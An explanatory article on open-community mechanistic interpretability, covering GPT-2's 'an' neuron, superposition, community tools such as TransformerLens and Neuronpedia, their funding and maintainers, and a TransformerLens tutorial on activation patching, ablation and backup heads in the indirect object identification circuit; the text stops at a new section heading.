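# Open communities in mechanistic interpretability: their shared tools, problem lists and results

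## What is mechanistic interpretability, and who works on it outside the big laboratories?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, by examining and changing its internal parts. It is needed because engineers design the training process, which sets millions or billions of numerical parameters, but nobody chooses or writes down the steps by which the finished network turns an input into an answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the field from two older lines of work: building models simple enough to read from the start, and explaining single decisions by measuring which inputs mattered most. Mechanistic researchers want to know how a model solves a whole class of problems. The paper's practical standard for understanding is being able to predict the network's behavior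 from its mechanism, or to change that behavior on purpose.

Much of this research happens at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since about 2022, a loose community of volunteers, students and independently funded researchers has also done it, using free software and models that anyone can download. One of their findings is that a single neuron makes a language model more likely to produce the word "an". This mechanism is simple enough to trace from the model's input to its output, and doing so introduces most of the field's vocabulary.

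### One prompt through a transformer

The result began as a hackathon entry, *We Discovered An Neuron*, posted by clementneo, and grew into a longer write-up, *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, in February 2023. The hackathon team wondered how GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, chooses between "a" and "an" when the right article depends on the next word and the model produces only one piece of text at a time. Their prompt set a pattern with a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, then continued with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". GPT-2 Large, the second-largest version, gave " an" a 64% probability.

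A transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and most later language models, first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. A leading space is part of the token, so " an" and "an" are different tokens. Longer or rarer words take several tokens. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

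The model then swaps each token for a list of numbers, 1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2. That list is the start of the token's residual stream, the running list to which every layer adds its output. At the end of the network it holds

$$x = x_0 + \sum_l (a_l + m_l)$$

where $x_0$ is the starting list, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are what the two parts of layer $l$, attention and MLP, have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and a layer affects later layers only through what it leaves there.

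The attention part consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head can read only from the streams of the current and earlier tokens, and it writes into the current token's stream. The apple-tree prompt depends on this movement because the model takes its prediction from the stream of the last token, " picked", which at the start contains nothing about apples. The team's experiments suggest that the information arrives around layer 26.

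The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part works on one token's stream at a time and has thousands of neurons per layer. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, called its activation, and adds a fixed direction back into the stream in proportion to that number. Researchers also use "activation" for the values in the stream and for anything else the model computes internally while processing an input.

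After the last layer comes the output. The model holds a vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary, and (leaving out a rescaling step) the dot product $z_t = u_t \cdot x$ is that token's score, or logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

The ratio between the probabilities of " an" and " a" depends only on the difference between their logits, and each extra point in favor of " an" multiplies that ratio by about 2.7. Because contributions to the stream are added together, one can also calculate a single neuron's direct effect on a logit. A neuron that writes direction $w$ with activation $c$ changes the logit of token $t$ by $c\,(u_t \cdot w)$. For neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large, $w$ lines up better with the vector for " an" than with that of any other token.

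The team found the right layer with the logit lens, which reads a middle layer's activations as if they were the last layer's to see which token ranks highest. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) first demonstrated it on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "GPT-3, an", the early predictions included "enormous" and "massive". After the next token, "aut", the middle layers predicted "oreceptor" before the model converged on "oregressive". On the apple-tree prompt, the readout shifts gradually toward " a" over the first 30 layers, then sharply toward " an" just after the MLP of layer 31. Such readouts can mislead. Lincroft and colleagues point out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that the model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

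Activation patching shows which internal parts of a model its output depends on. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the researcher overwrites some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and watches how the output changes. For example, GPT-2 Large favors " an" as the next token when the prompt contains "apple", and " a" when "lemon" replaces it. Copying only neuron 892's activation from the apple run into the lemon run restored 50% of the original logit difference between the two tokens.

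That is strong evidence, but only about one pair of prompts. The team also ran the model on about ten million tokens of varied text and found that " an" was the top prediction more often when the neuron's activation was higher, so the effect isn't limited to prompts about fruit. They could not explain how the earlier layers determine that " an" should come before "apple".

### Features, circuits and superposition

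Neuron 892 is a convenient example because it has one role that people can name. The more general unit is the feature, a property of the input that a model represents internally, often as a direction among its activations. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found families of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that activate on curves at particular angles. A circuit is a set of internal parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. One circuit in InceptionV1 combines features for wheels and windows into a feature for cars.

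Elhage and colleagues analyzed a circuit in a small language model with two layers of attention. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "Durs" and "ley". An attention head in the first layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. When "Durs" appears again, a head in the second layer attends to the earlier token marked as following "Durs", which is "ley", and raises its logit, the model's score for it as the next token. The researchers call the second-layer head an induction head. It also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, a much harder test than ordinary text because knowledge of English doesn't help.

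Neurons and features often don't match one to one. Olah and colleagues described an InceptionV1 neuron that activates on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that activates on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and one neuron takes part in several unrelated features.

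In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition by training tiny networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighboring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) on each neighbor. If features are rare, two of them seldom occur together, and the network can filter out most of these small false readings. Larger spaces can hold many more features while keeping the false readings small, because $n$ dimensions have room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions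 grows exponentially with $n$.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate a model's overlapping features. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, so that people can examine each dictionary entry, or latent, by itself. Bricken and colleagues used one to split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents, and found most of the latents easier to interpret than the neurons.

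Superposition is now in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for it, including a car circuit that Cammarata and Olah had published in *Zoom In*. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (positive and negative activations, counted separately) in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main job. The number comes from preliminary audits and, as Cammarata says, depends on what one is willing to call "one thing". In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons write into the residual stream instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This can be true even if unrelated inputs activate the same neuron, as earlier work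 observed. For example, one neuron in their study adds the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its inputs look unrelated although its output is quite simple.

In late November, inneratom-ai (2026) replied from outside the companies with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within a fixed rise in prediction error. The limit was 2.9%, taken from an earlier test of a single model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the count rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. This does not refute the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But an explanation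 with 286,000 parts per token would be hard to use even if every part had a clear label.

### Why outsiders can do this work, and where they have to stop

inneratom-ai could check a company's claim without asking the company because the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Many useful ones are small. GPT-2 Large has 774 million parameters, which take up about 3 gigabytes at four bytes each, and an ordinary laptop can hold that. Free cloud notebooks such as Google's Colab cover somewhat larger models, and nostalgebraist published the logit lens with such a notebook, so that readers could rerun it on their own sentences. A beginners' tutorial, *The Logit Lens*, does the same with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and budgets one to two hours for it.

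Feedback is also fast. The lemon experiment requires no training, only a few runs of an existing model on a short prompt, so a researcher gets the answer within minutes and loses little time on a wrong guess. Some questions can be answered without code. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of models, has a page for a latent in GPT-2 Small that activates on the word "an".

People can start doing interpretability with little technical training, as Lincroft and colleagues showed in a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students, none with a background in machine-learning research. The students worked through a logit lens notebook on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which ran remotely on the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared research service. Of the ten who finished, nine found hints of something interesting on prompts of their own. One gave the model a list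 of pairs (man and woman, actor and actress) that broke off after "pilot", and saw "steward" rank high in the middle layers, though the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably for "copilot". That student and others were unsure how to draw conclusions about the model in general from what they saw. The free notebook made a first observation easy, but it did not teach the skills needed for an experiment that supports a general claim.

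The firmest limit on outside researchers is access to the strongest models. The companies that make them keep the weights private, and customers receive only text, so they cannot read or replace activations. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a finding on a small model carries over to the systems most people use. Small models also lack some behaviors altogether. The hackathon team started with GPT-2 Small but gave up on it because they could hardly find a prompt that made it favor " an".

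Computing budgets also limit researchers, even when a model's weights are public. Cammarata's employer, the interpretability company Goodfire, reports results on models with up to trillions of parameters. At two bytes each, one trillion parameters fill two terabytes of memory. Making new tools can also take far more computing than using them. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoder on 8 billion data points to study a model with a single layer. Remote services help researchers run large models, but the researchers then depend on which models the service hosts.

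### Who counts as a member

The open community is made up of people who do this research with shared public tools and outside any single employer's research plan. Some are unpaid, and others have grants or stipends. They include hackathon entrants, students who choose their own topics, and people living on a grant while they change careers.

The line between work inside and outside the big laboratories is blurry. Shone and Dunlap did their neuron study in the Anthropic Fellows Program and published it on a company blog, but they used an open-weight Llama model that was available to any volunteer. Neel Nanda is listed with Anthropic on the 2021 transformer paper and with Google DeepMind on the 2025 review, and he also created TransformerLens, the free library that the hackathon team thanked him for. Olah and colleagues were at OpenAI when they invited readers of *Zoom In* to join the project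 on a public Slack. The 2025 review has 29 authors, including Sharkey and Chughtai, who came from big laboratories, nonprofits, start-ups, universities and MATS, a mentoring program for new researchers.

It seems more useful to classify the work by whether it is open than by who does it. A free software library is one of the community's tools, whoever pays its author. A study of a company's private model is not open work, even if a student on a stipend does it, because nobody outside the company can repeat it.

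The "an" neuron project raises questions that matter for the whole community. No supervisor assigned the puzzle, so how do people in this position choose their problems? The team posted its write-up directly to the forum LessWrong. A reader there asked why the neuron's contribution looked so much smaller than its layer's, and the team added a note on the scales of the graphs. How thorough is this kind of checking, and who repeats the experiments? After several years of such projects, what have they contributed that other researchers still use?

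## How did the community form, and who keeps its tools running?

Before the open community had its own tools, its members met on the Discord server of EleutherAI, a research group that grew out of that public server and trains its own open-weight models. Anyone could join its interpretability channels. By then, university researchers in natural language processing were already studying the insides of language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe how the mechanistic community formed separately alongside this older one, and they identify four current meanings of "mechanistic". The strictest requires a causal claim about the model, while another refers to a cultural movement and has little to do with method.

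### The first tools and meeting places

Neel Nanda wrote the community's first widely used tool. After leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to try independent research, Nanda found plenty of free software for training and running models but very little for looking inside them. Nanda therefore wrote EasyTransformer, a library that lets a researcher read and change a model's activations with a few lines of code. Nanda later renamed it TransformerLens, and it is now the community's best-known library. Its public repository dates from August 26, 2022. In an early README, Nanda credits much of the interface to Garcon, a tool that Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built at Anthropic. TransformerLens thus began partly as a free rebuild of Garcon, whose capabilities Nanda already knew.

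In December 2022 Nanda published a list of problems for newcomers, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Two resources made it easier to start on them. Nanda's website Neuroscope showed the texts that most activated each neuron in several language models, so a beginner could look for something to investigate in a web browser. Jay Bailey made a spreadsheet of all the problems, where people could find collaborators by leaving their contact details beside the problem they were working on.

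Collaborators were hard to find. AI Safety Camp, a program that puts volunteers into research teams, offered a project on how transformers carry out search, and 46 applicants made it their first choice. Many people who wanted an interpretability project didn't get into the camp. In 2023, *Creating a Discord server for mechanistic interpretability* invited them to form teams outside the camp. A reader asked why EleutherAI's server, which then had over 22,000 members, wasn't good enough. The replies were that it suited people who wanted to follow the field, but small projects weren't happening there and it wasn't a place for beginners' questions.

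The new server grew more in membership than in activity. In *Mechanistic interpretability Discord events and research*, a funding appeal on Manifund from about 2026, the two organizers count over 3,000 members and say that the server has "never been very active" for its size. (Manifund is a website where people post projects for donors to fund.) Discord's totals include everyone who joined and never left, so EleutherAI's total of 22,000 is also a poor measure of how many people took part. The steadiest activity seems to be a reading group. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Reading Group*, organizers shortlist four or five papers a week and members vote on which to discuss.

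The organizers do all this in their free time. They asked for anything from $500, mostly for computing, to $180,000, which would pay both of them to work full-time for a year. They say their plan could fail in several ways, including if people don't want to use the server.

A third meeting place, the Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability Slack, is tied more closely to the software. As of June 2026, the TransformerLens README still directs users there to propose large changes and show their projects, and to GitHub, which hosts the code, to report bugs. Because the maintainers are on the Slack, users have a reason to return that a general chat server doesn't offer.

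### Neuronpedia, from game to research service

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 Small. Lin recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025) that it combined data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment team with the data behind Neuroscope. His first idea for making it useful was a role-playing game with pixel art. Players read texts that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation of what it responded to, which a language model then scored. In another mode, they verified explanations to earn "Bones", a currency for buying hats for their characters and pets. Lin hoped to use the results to train models to explain neurons accurately on their own.

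The game collected over 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. But the scoring was flawed, as Lin had pointed out in the post launching Neuronpedia to the public, so a higher score did not always mean a better explanation. If a neuron's strongest activations all fall on "cat" in phrases such as "blue cat" and "white cat", the right explanation is "cat with a color before it", but the scoring method often ranked "the word 'cat'" higher.

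Lin also found it hard to make the game both fun and useful. Unlike a word puzzle, a neuron may have no right answer, and players could feel that the scores were unfair. Lin concluded that the game was too narrow, serving only one part of one research question, and closed it in early 2024. Lin then turned the site into a service for researchers, with Joseph Bloom setting the direction. Bloom, then an independent researcher, had released SAELens, a library for training and using sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia began hosting other people's autoencoders and let researchers query them from their own code.

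On March 31, 2025, Lin released Neuronpedia's code along with more than four terabytes of data, covering 11 models and over 60 million latents and other units. Until then, Neuronpedia's engineers had to build the feature for each new research collaboration and check with the researcher that it was right. The release let researchers write the technical part themselves. It also let anyone run a private copy, which gives some protection against the site closing. Lin still expected to do most of the work while the documentation was incomplete. By April 2026, people had forked (copied) the Neuronpedia repository on GitHub 98 times, and 72 issues were open.

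Neuronpedia and SAELens now belong to one small organization, Decode Research. David Chanin leads the development of SAELens, and Bloom has moved to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to lead its work on model transparency.

### One maintainer at a time

TransformerLens had four lead maintainers in under four years. Nanda created it, and by version 1.6.1 its package page listed Bloom as the maintainer. At the end of March 2024, Bloom asked Bryce Meyer to take over. Meyer was a software engineer with nearly 15 years of experience and a recent interest in AI safety. Jonah Larson, another software engineer, took over in February 2026.

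Meyer inherited a backlog of code improvements from contributors, many of whom had waited a long time for an answer. In *TransformerLens 2.0* (2024), Meyer reports merging about 30 of these contributions, from around 20 people, during a first month of part-time work. The library evidently had volunteers willing to write code but lacked someone to review it, a shortage that can stall such a project. One part-time engineer was enough to clear the backlog. Meyer also found that earlier releases had removed or renamed parts of the library, so a project written for version 1.0 might fail under version 1.17. Meyer then adopted stricter rules about such changes.

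Supporting new models was a bigger problem, and routine maintenance could not solve it. Nanda had built the library around a single transformer implementation. This let the same analysis code work on many models, but somebody had to translate every new kind of model into that implementation and check that the outputs still matched. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) acknowledges that support fell behind the field while requests for missing models accumulated. Meyer's solution was to leave each model's original code unchanged and put a common interface around it.

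In 2025 Meyer asked on Manifund for $10,000 to finish this redesign over two months, plus $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor Meyer was mentoring. Raising $30,000 in total would have funded Meyer's work through the rest of the year. One supporter wrote that over 500 public code repositories depended on the library, including some from Meta and from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nanda, who had suggested the application, paid for the two months. He disclosed a conflict of interest, since he had created the library and would probably use the new version. Meyer later reported that full-time development was funded until the end of 2025.

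The redesign took longer than planned. The two months were meant to produce a test version, and the finished release came out on April 17, 2026, with Larson as maintainer. It supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, while version 2.0 covered roughly two dozen model families. Larson's only explanation for the change of maintainer is that Meyer needed to take a step back. Larson credits Meyer with much of the design.

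Both handovers worked, but they depended on personal connections. Meyer got the job in a conversation with Bloom, and Larson heard about the library through working with Meyer on other software. Neither announcement mentions a search for candidates. The second handover looks better prepared, because Larson had been contributing since the fall of 2025 and could ask Meyer questions while finishing the release. The June 2026 README lists both as maintainers. Larson is also trying to reduce the maintenance work with a tool that has Anthropic's model Claude draft the code needed to support a new architecture.

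Neuronpedia has not yet had to replace Lin, and its small team has been taking on more work. In January 2026 the site ran several models on nnsight, a library from the National Deep Inference Fabric. By the end of August it had its own software for running models and reading their activations. In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (2026) describes this software as the basis for all of the site's production work and reports over 40 times the throughput of the standard HuggingFace library on one big model. However, the same organization now has another complicated program to keep up to date.

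There is still a good argument for having several such programs. Lin's team compared its engine's outputs with those of other interpretability tools on more than 50 models, found errors in the other tools and helped fix them. If everyone had relied on a single library, a wrong number from it could have entered many papers with no second number to check it against.

### Who pays

The earliest documented grants were small and went to individuals. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes a program that gives people budgets and lets them choose the recipients. In July 2023 two of these grantmakers, Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, the first money it received, and $25,000 to Bloom for six months of research. Bloom used that time to release SAELens, among other things. Manifund was raising money when it presented this as one of its best results, but the outcome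 is easy to verify because both tools are still in use.

When the game opened to the public, Lin's three-month grant was about to run out, and Lin had spent personal savings on servers and other bills. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports work on AI risk, then provided a year of funding. In a 2025 announcement, Lin also thanks AISTOF (the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and OpenAI's Superalignment team. Neither Lin nor Manifund says how much any of these gave. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) has no entry for Decode or Neuronpedia, so the fund's support probably came from a different round.

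Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a much bigger funder of AI safety research, but it isn't among the donors that Lin thanks or that Manifund lists for Neuronpedia. Manifund reports that Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a research group formed when Timaeus and Resolution merged. By comparison, Meyer requested $13,000, including the mentee's share, for two months of work on a library that hundreds of projects depend on.

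Ordinary users give little money that is publicly visible. Decode takes donations through Ashgro, a charity that handles money for small projects, and the only donor shown on its public page is Chanin, who develops SAELens. Almost all the identifiable funding therefore comes from people and funds concerned with the risks of AI. Their grants tend to be short, which suits a research project with an end date better than a library that needs maintenance whenever a company releases a new model.

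It also gives individual donors a lot of influence. Nanda could see a problem in TransformerLens, suggest that Meyer apply to fix it, and pay for the work without going through a committee. The process was fast, and the redesign has addressed a complaint Nanda had often heard from users. A tool without such a supporter might have waited much longer for a fix.

### Laboratories as suppliers

Companies were involved from the beginning, through Garcon and the OpenAI data in the first version of Neuronpedia. Their role has since grown from contributing ideas to supplying finished research materials. Google DeepMind worked with Bloom on Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma models. In June 2025 Neuronpedia announced its first collaboration with Anthropic. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes it as a free service for making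 attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how latents influence one another and the output on one prompt.

Two more such releases came in January 2026, and *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) presents both. One is DeepMind's second Gemma Scope, which has more than 64 million latents across ten Gemma 3 models. The other is a demonstration, made with Anthropic, of a Llama model whose activations are held within limits to keep it from drifting from its usual assistant persona. Visitors can try to make the model misbehave and share what they find. In May, Anthropic and Neuronpedia worked together again, on a method for turning activations into text. Lin (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders* and called for outside contributions.

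The company gets a public showcase and many unpaid testers from this, and outsiders get methods and trained parts they could rarely afford to make. The work also continues after the company publishes. Anthropic's library for attribution graphs, circuit-tracer, at first handled only selected models. Michael Hanna, Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and Chanin extended it to work with any model in HuggingFace's Transformers library, provided that the user writes a short mapping of the model's parts.

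Judging by its announcements, AI laboratories do not appear to have taken over Neuronpedia's agenda. Of the twelve posts on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, between March 2025 and October 2026, three name Anthropic as a collaborator in the title or subtitle, and one of those also names Google DeepMind. The October 2026 post features a project with the MIT Media Lab. Neuronpedia has also added AxBench, an academic benchmark whose "concepts" are an alternative to sparse autoencoder latents.

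It is therefore fair to call these tools "community-run" in the sense that people outside the large laboratories review the code, fix the servers and decide what to add. The open license on Neuronpedia's code also lets others keep the site running if a company loses interest in it. But the term is misleading about the source of the most expensive contents, such as the autoencoders Google makes for Gemma. An autoencoder trained on one model's activations cannot simply be moved to the next model. If Google stopped making them, the existing collections could stay online for years, but somebody else would have to pay to train the next one.

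## How does TransformerLens let a researcher look inside a model?

Many experiments need only an open-weight model and TransformerLens, not an autoencoder. The library doesn't interpret anything, so the researcher still has to decide where to look and what to compare.

### Reading and replacing activations

The library gives access to a model's activations through hook points. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* defines a hook point as a named module inside the model that normally passes its input through unchanged. If a researcher attaches a function to it, the function receives the activation and can copy it, edit it or return a replacement. The model then continues with the resulting activation.

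Nanda demonstrates this with a tiny network in the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*. The network squares its input and adds 3, then squares the result and subtracts 4. With an input of 5, the hook points record 5, 25, 28, 784 and 780. A function that replaced the 28 with 10 would change the final output to 96.

The same operations work on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers per token. This code loads the model, runs it on a sentence and reads one activation:

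```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()

clean = "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to"
clean_logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(clean)
saved = cache["blocks.5.hook_in"]
```

`run_with_cache` returns the logits and a cache that stores the run's activations by hook point name. Layer numbering starts at zero, so `blocks.5.hook_in` is the residual stream as it enters the sixth layer. Its shape is 1 × 15 × 768, for one prompt, 15 tokens and 768 numbers per token. The sentence has 14 tokens, including the comma, and the library adds one to mark the beginning of the text. `enable_compatibility_mode` changes the weights in ways that matter for some experiments.

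To replace an activation, the researcher writes a short function and names the hook point where it should act:

```python
corrupted = "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to"

def patch(activation, hook):
    activation[:, 10, :] = saved[:, 10, :]
    return activation

patched_logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    corrupted, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.hook_in", patch)])
```

Position 10 is the name in the second half of the sentence, the only place where the two prompts differ. The function overwrites that token's stream with the one from the first run and leaves the other 14 unchanged. The last step is to compare `patched_logits` with the logits from an ordinary run on each prompt. This method is called activation patching, and the "an" neuron team used it with apples and lemons.

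A simpler intervention is ablation, which removes a part of the model by setting its activations to zero. In the main demo, Nanda removes one attention head from the first layer while the model reads the opening of the GPT-2 paper's abstract. This raises the model's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy loss, from 3.999 to 5.453. (Nanda calls it head 7 in the text, but the code removes head 8.) The head clearly matters for this passage, but the increase in loss doesn't show what the head does.

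Caching everything uses a lot of memory on larger models or long texts, so the researcher can cache only particular hook points and stop the run once the model has computed them. If an error interrupts a run, the attached function may stay in place and silently alter the next experiment. Short prompts are also sensitive to whether the marker at the beginning is included. Attention weights must add up to one, and Nanda explains that an inactive head usually puts its attention on the first token. On one sentence about Claire and Mary, leaving out the marker reduced the model's preference for the right name from 6.754 logits to 2.782.

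### An experiment with two names

The sentence about John and Mary comes from a task called indirect object identification. John gives the bag, so the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. In the paper *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy, Alexandre Variengien and others at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, traced how GPT-2 Small does this and described a circuit of 26 attention heads. Nanda said in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* that he thought it was maybe the third well-understood circuit in a real model.

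Nanda then wrote a faster and looser version of the analysis as a lesson, TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*. It uses four sentences, each in two versions, so that each name is the right answer once. The measure is the logit difference

$$d = z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $z_{\text{right}}$ and $z_{\text{wrong}}$ are the logits of the two names at the last token. Anything that raises both names equally cancels out, including the model's recognition that a name should come next. Over the eight prompts $d$ averages 3.55, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model prefers the right name every time, by between 1.72 and 5.77 logits.

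Patching pairs each of these clean prompts with a corrupted one. For example, "John gave the bag to" becomes "Mary gave the bag to", with the rest of the sentence unchanged. The researcher still subtracts John's logit from Mary's, so $d$ becomes negative when the model correctly answers "John". The average of $d$ on the corrupted prompts is −3.55, exactly the negative of the clean average, because the corrupted set contains the same eight prompts in a different order.

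Patching copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. The score is the share of the gap that the copy closes:

$$s = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. If a patch left the model favoring neither name, with $d = 0$, the score would be 3.55 / 7.10, or 0.5. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1 when a patch pushes the model further toward the wrong or the right name.

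Nanda first patched the residual stream at every layer and every token, which takes 12 × 15 = 180 runs. Up to about layer 7, only the stream at the name in the second half of the prompt matters, and copying it restores nearly the whole difference. In layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last token, " to". The start and end of this pattern were certain in advance. Before the first layer, the two prompts differ only in that name, so copying its stream turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the final token. The experiment showed that the effect moves within two layers and that hardly any other token is involved.

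Nanda next patched each of the 144 attention heads. An attention head computes where to look and, separately, what to copy from there, and the library has hook points for both. This made it possible to patch one without the other, and the important heads fell into three groups:

| Heads | What mattered when patched | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| L3H0, L5H5, L6H9 | where they look, from the second-half name | detect that this name has occurred before |
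| L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | what they copy to the last token | carry that information to " to" |
| L9H9, L10H7, L11H10 | where they look, from the last token | look at the other name and change its logit |

The heads' roles were at first a guess, which Nanda checked by plotting where each head attends. The plots matched the guess except for L5H5 (head 5 in layer 5) and L6H9, which attend to the word after the earlier name instead of the name itself. Induction heads behave this way, and Nanda had a separate test for them. In the main demo, the model processes the same 50 random tokens twice, and a hook function measures how much each head attends exactly 49 places back, to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence. L5H5 scores extremely high. GPT-2 seems to reuse a general mechanism for repeated text to detect a repeated name.

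A researcher can calculate each head's direct effect on the logits in the same way as for neuron 892. In the last group, L9H9 and L9H6 strongly favor the right name, while L10H7 and L11H10 surprisingly work against it. L10H7 alone makes the wrong name about seven times more likely, and Nanda did not know why.

These groups match the broad outline that the Redwood team had found, but Nanda recovered only about ten of the 26 heads. He also knew the team's answer beforehand and admits to "cheating somewhat". The notebook is therefore good evidence that a few standard tools can recover the main parts of a known circuit in one sitting, but weaker evidence that a beginner would find an unknown circuit as easily.

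### What a patching score can support

Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behavior. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the behavior breaks without the clean ones, and the results can differ. If the model needs clean input from two heads at once, copying clean activations from only one of them won't restore the behavior, so the researcher would miss both heads. Corrupting either head in the clean run would break the behavior and show that the head matters. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one in the corrupted run brings the behavior back, but corrupting one in the clean run doesn't break it, so the researcher would find the heads only with the first test.

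Every score also depends on the pair of prompts. *How to think about activation patching* points out that most of the model's work on the sentence is the same whichever name is the indirect object, and patching hides this shared work by design. This lets a researcher study one circuit without understanding everything else the model is doing. But the experiment cannot reveal the parts that recognize John and Mary as names, or those that make the model produce a name instead of "the". A different corruption, such as reversing the names at the start of the sentence, could reveal parts that this one misses.

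Patching single heads doesn't show how they are connected either. The scores and plots fit the account in which one group of heads passes information to the next, but confirming it takes further experiments on the links between heads. The average can also mislead, because errors in opposite directions on different prompts can cancel out. According to a later comment on *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, a reviewer of the Redwood paper objected to its use of the mean logit difference and raised the mean absolute difference as the alternative. With only eight prompts, it is easy to print every value next to the average, as Nanda does for the clean runs.

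### Backup heads

L9H9 contributes 2.99 to the average logit difference, more than any other head. If the other heads behaved as before, removing it would reduce the difference from 3.55 to 0.57. When Nanda set its output at the last token to zero, the difference fell only to 2.92. (Nanda's text gives the result as 2.99, which is actually the head's own contribution.)

Other heads had compensated for most of the loss. L10H7, which normally works against the right name, did so less strongly, which added about 1 to the difference. L10H10 added about 0.8, and several other heads made smaller changes. The Redwood team had already found such backup heads, which do part of a missing head's job. Nanda had missed them in his first pass because they do little while L9H9 is working.

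A researcher who used only ablation would see a drop of 0.63 and might well dismiss L9H9 as minor. But ablation measures how well the model performs without the head, which can differ greatly from what the head contributes when it is present. A small drop is therefore poor evidence that a part is unimportant, unless the researcher also checks how later parts responded.

Some of the recovery might come from LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it. Removing a large contribution makes the stream smaller, so the final rescaling enlarges everything that remains. A commenter on *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* notes that this contributes to self-repair in language models. The effect is minor here, since the final scale changed by about 4% on average, and 4% of the remaining 0.57 is only 0.02. Nanda left it as an exercise to explain why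 the backup heads respond as they do.

Setting a head to zero can also put the model in a state that never occurs on real text and damage unrelated computations, because the head's normal output may be far from zero. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching instead of ablation in most situations. A patched-in activation comes from a real run, although it may still fit badly with the rest of the run that receives it.

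### Same probabilities, different internal numbers

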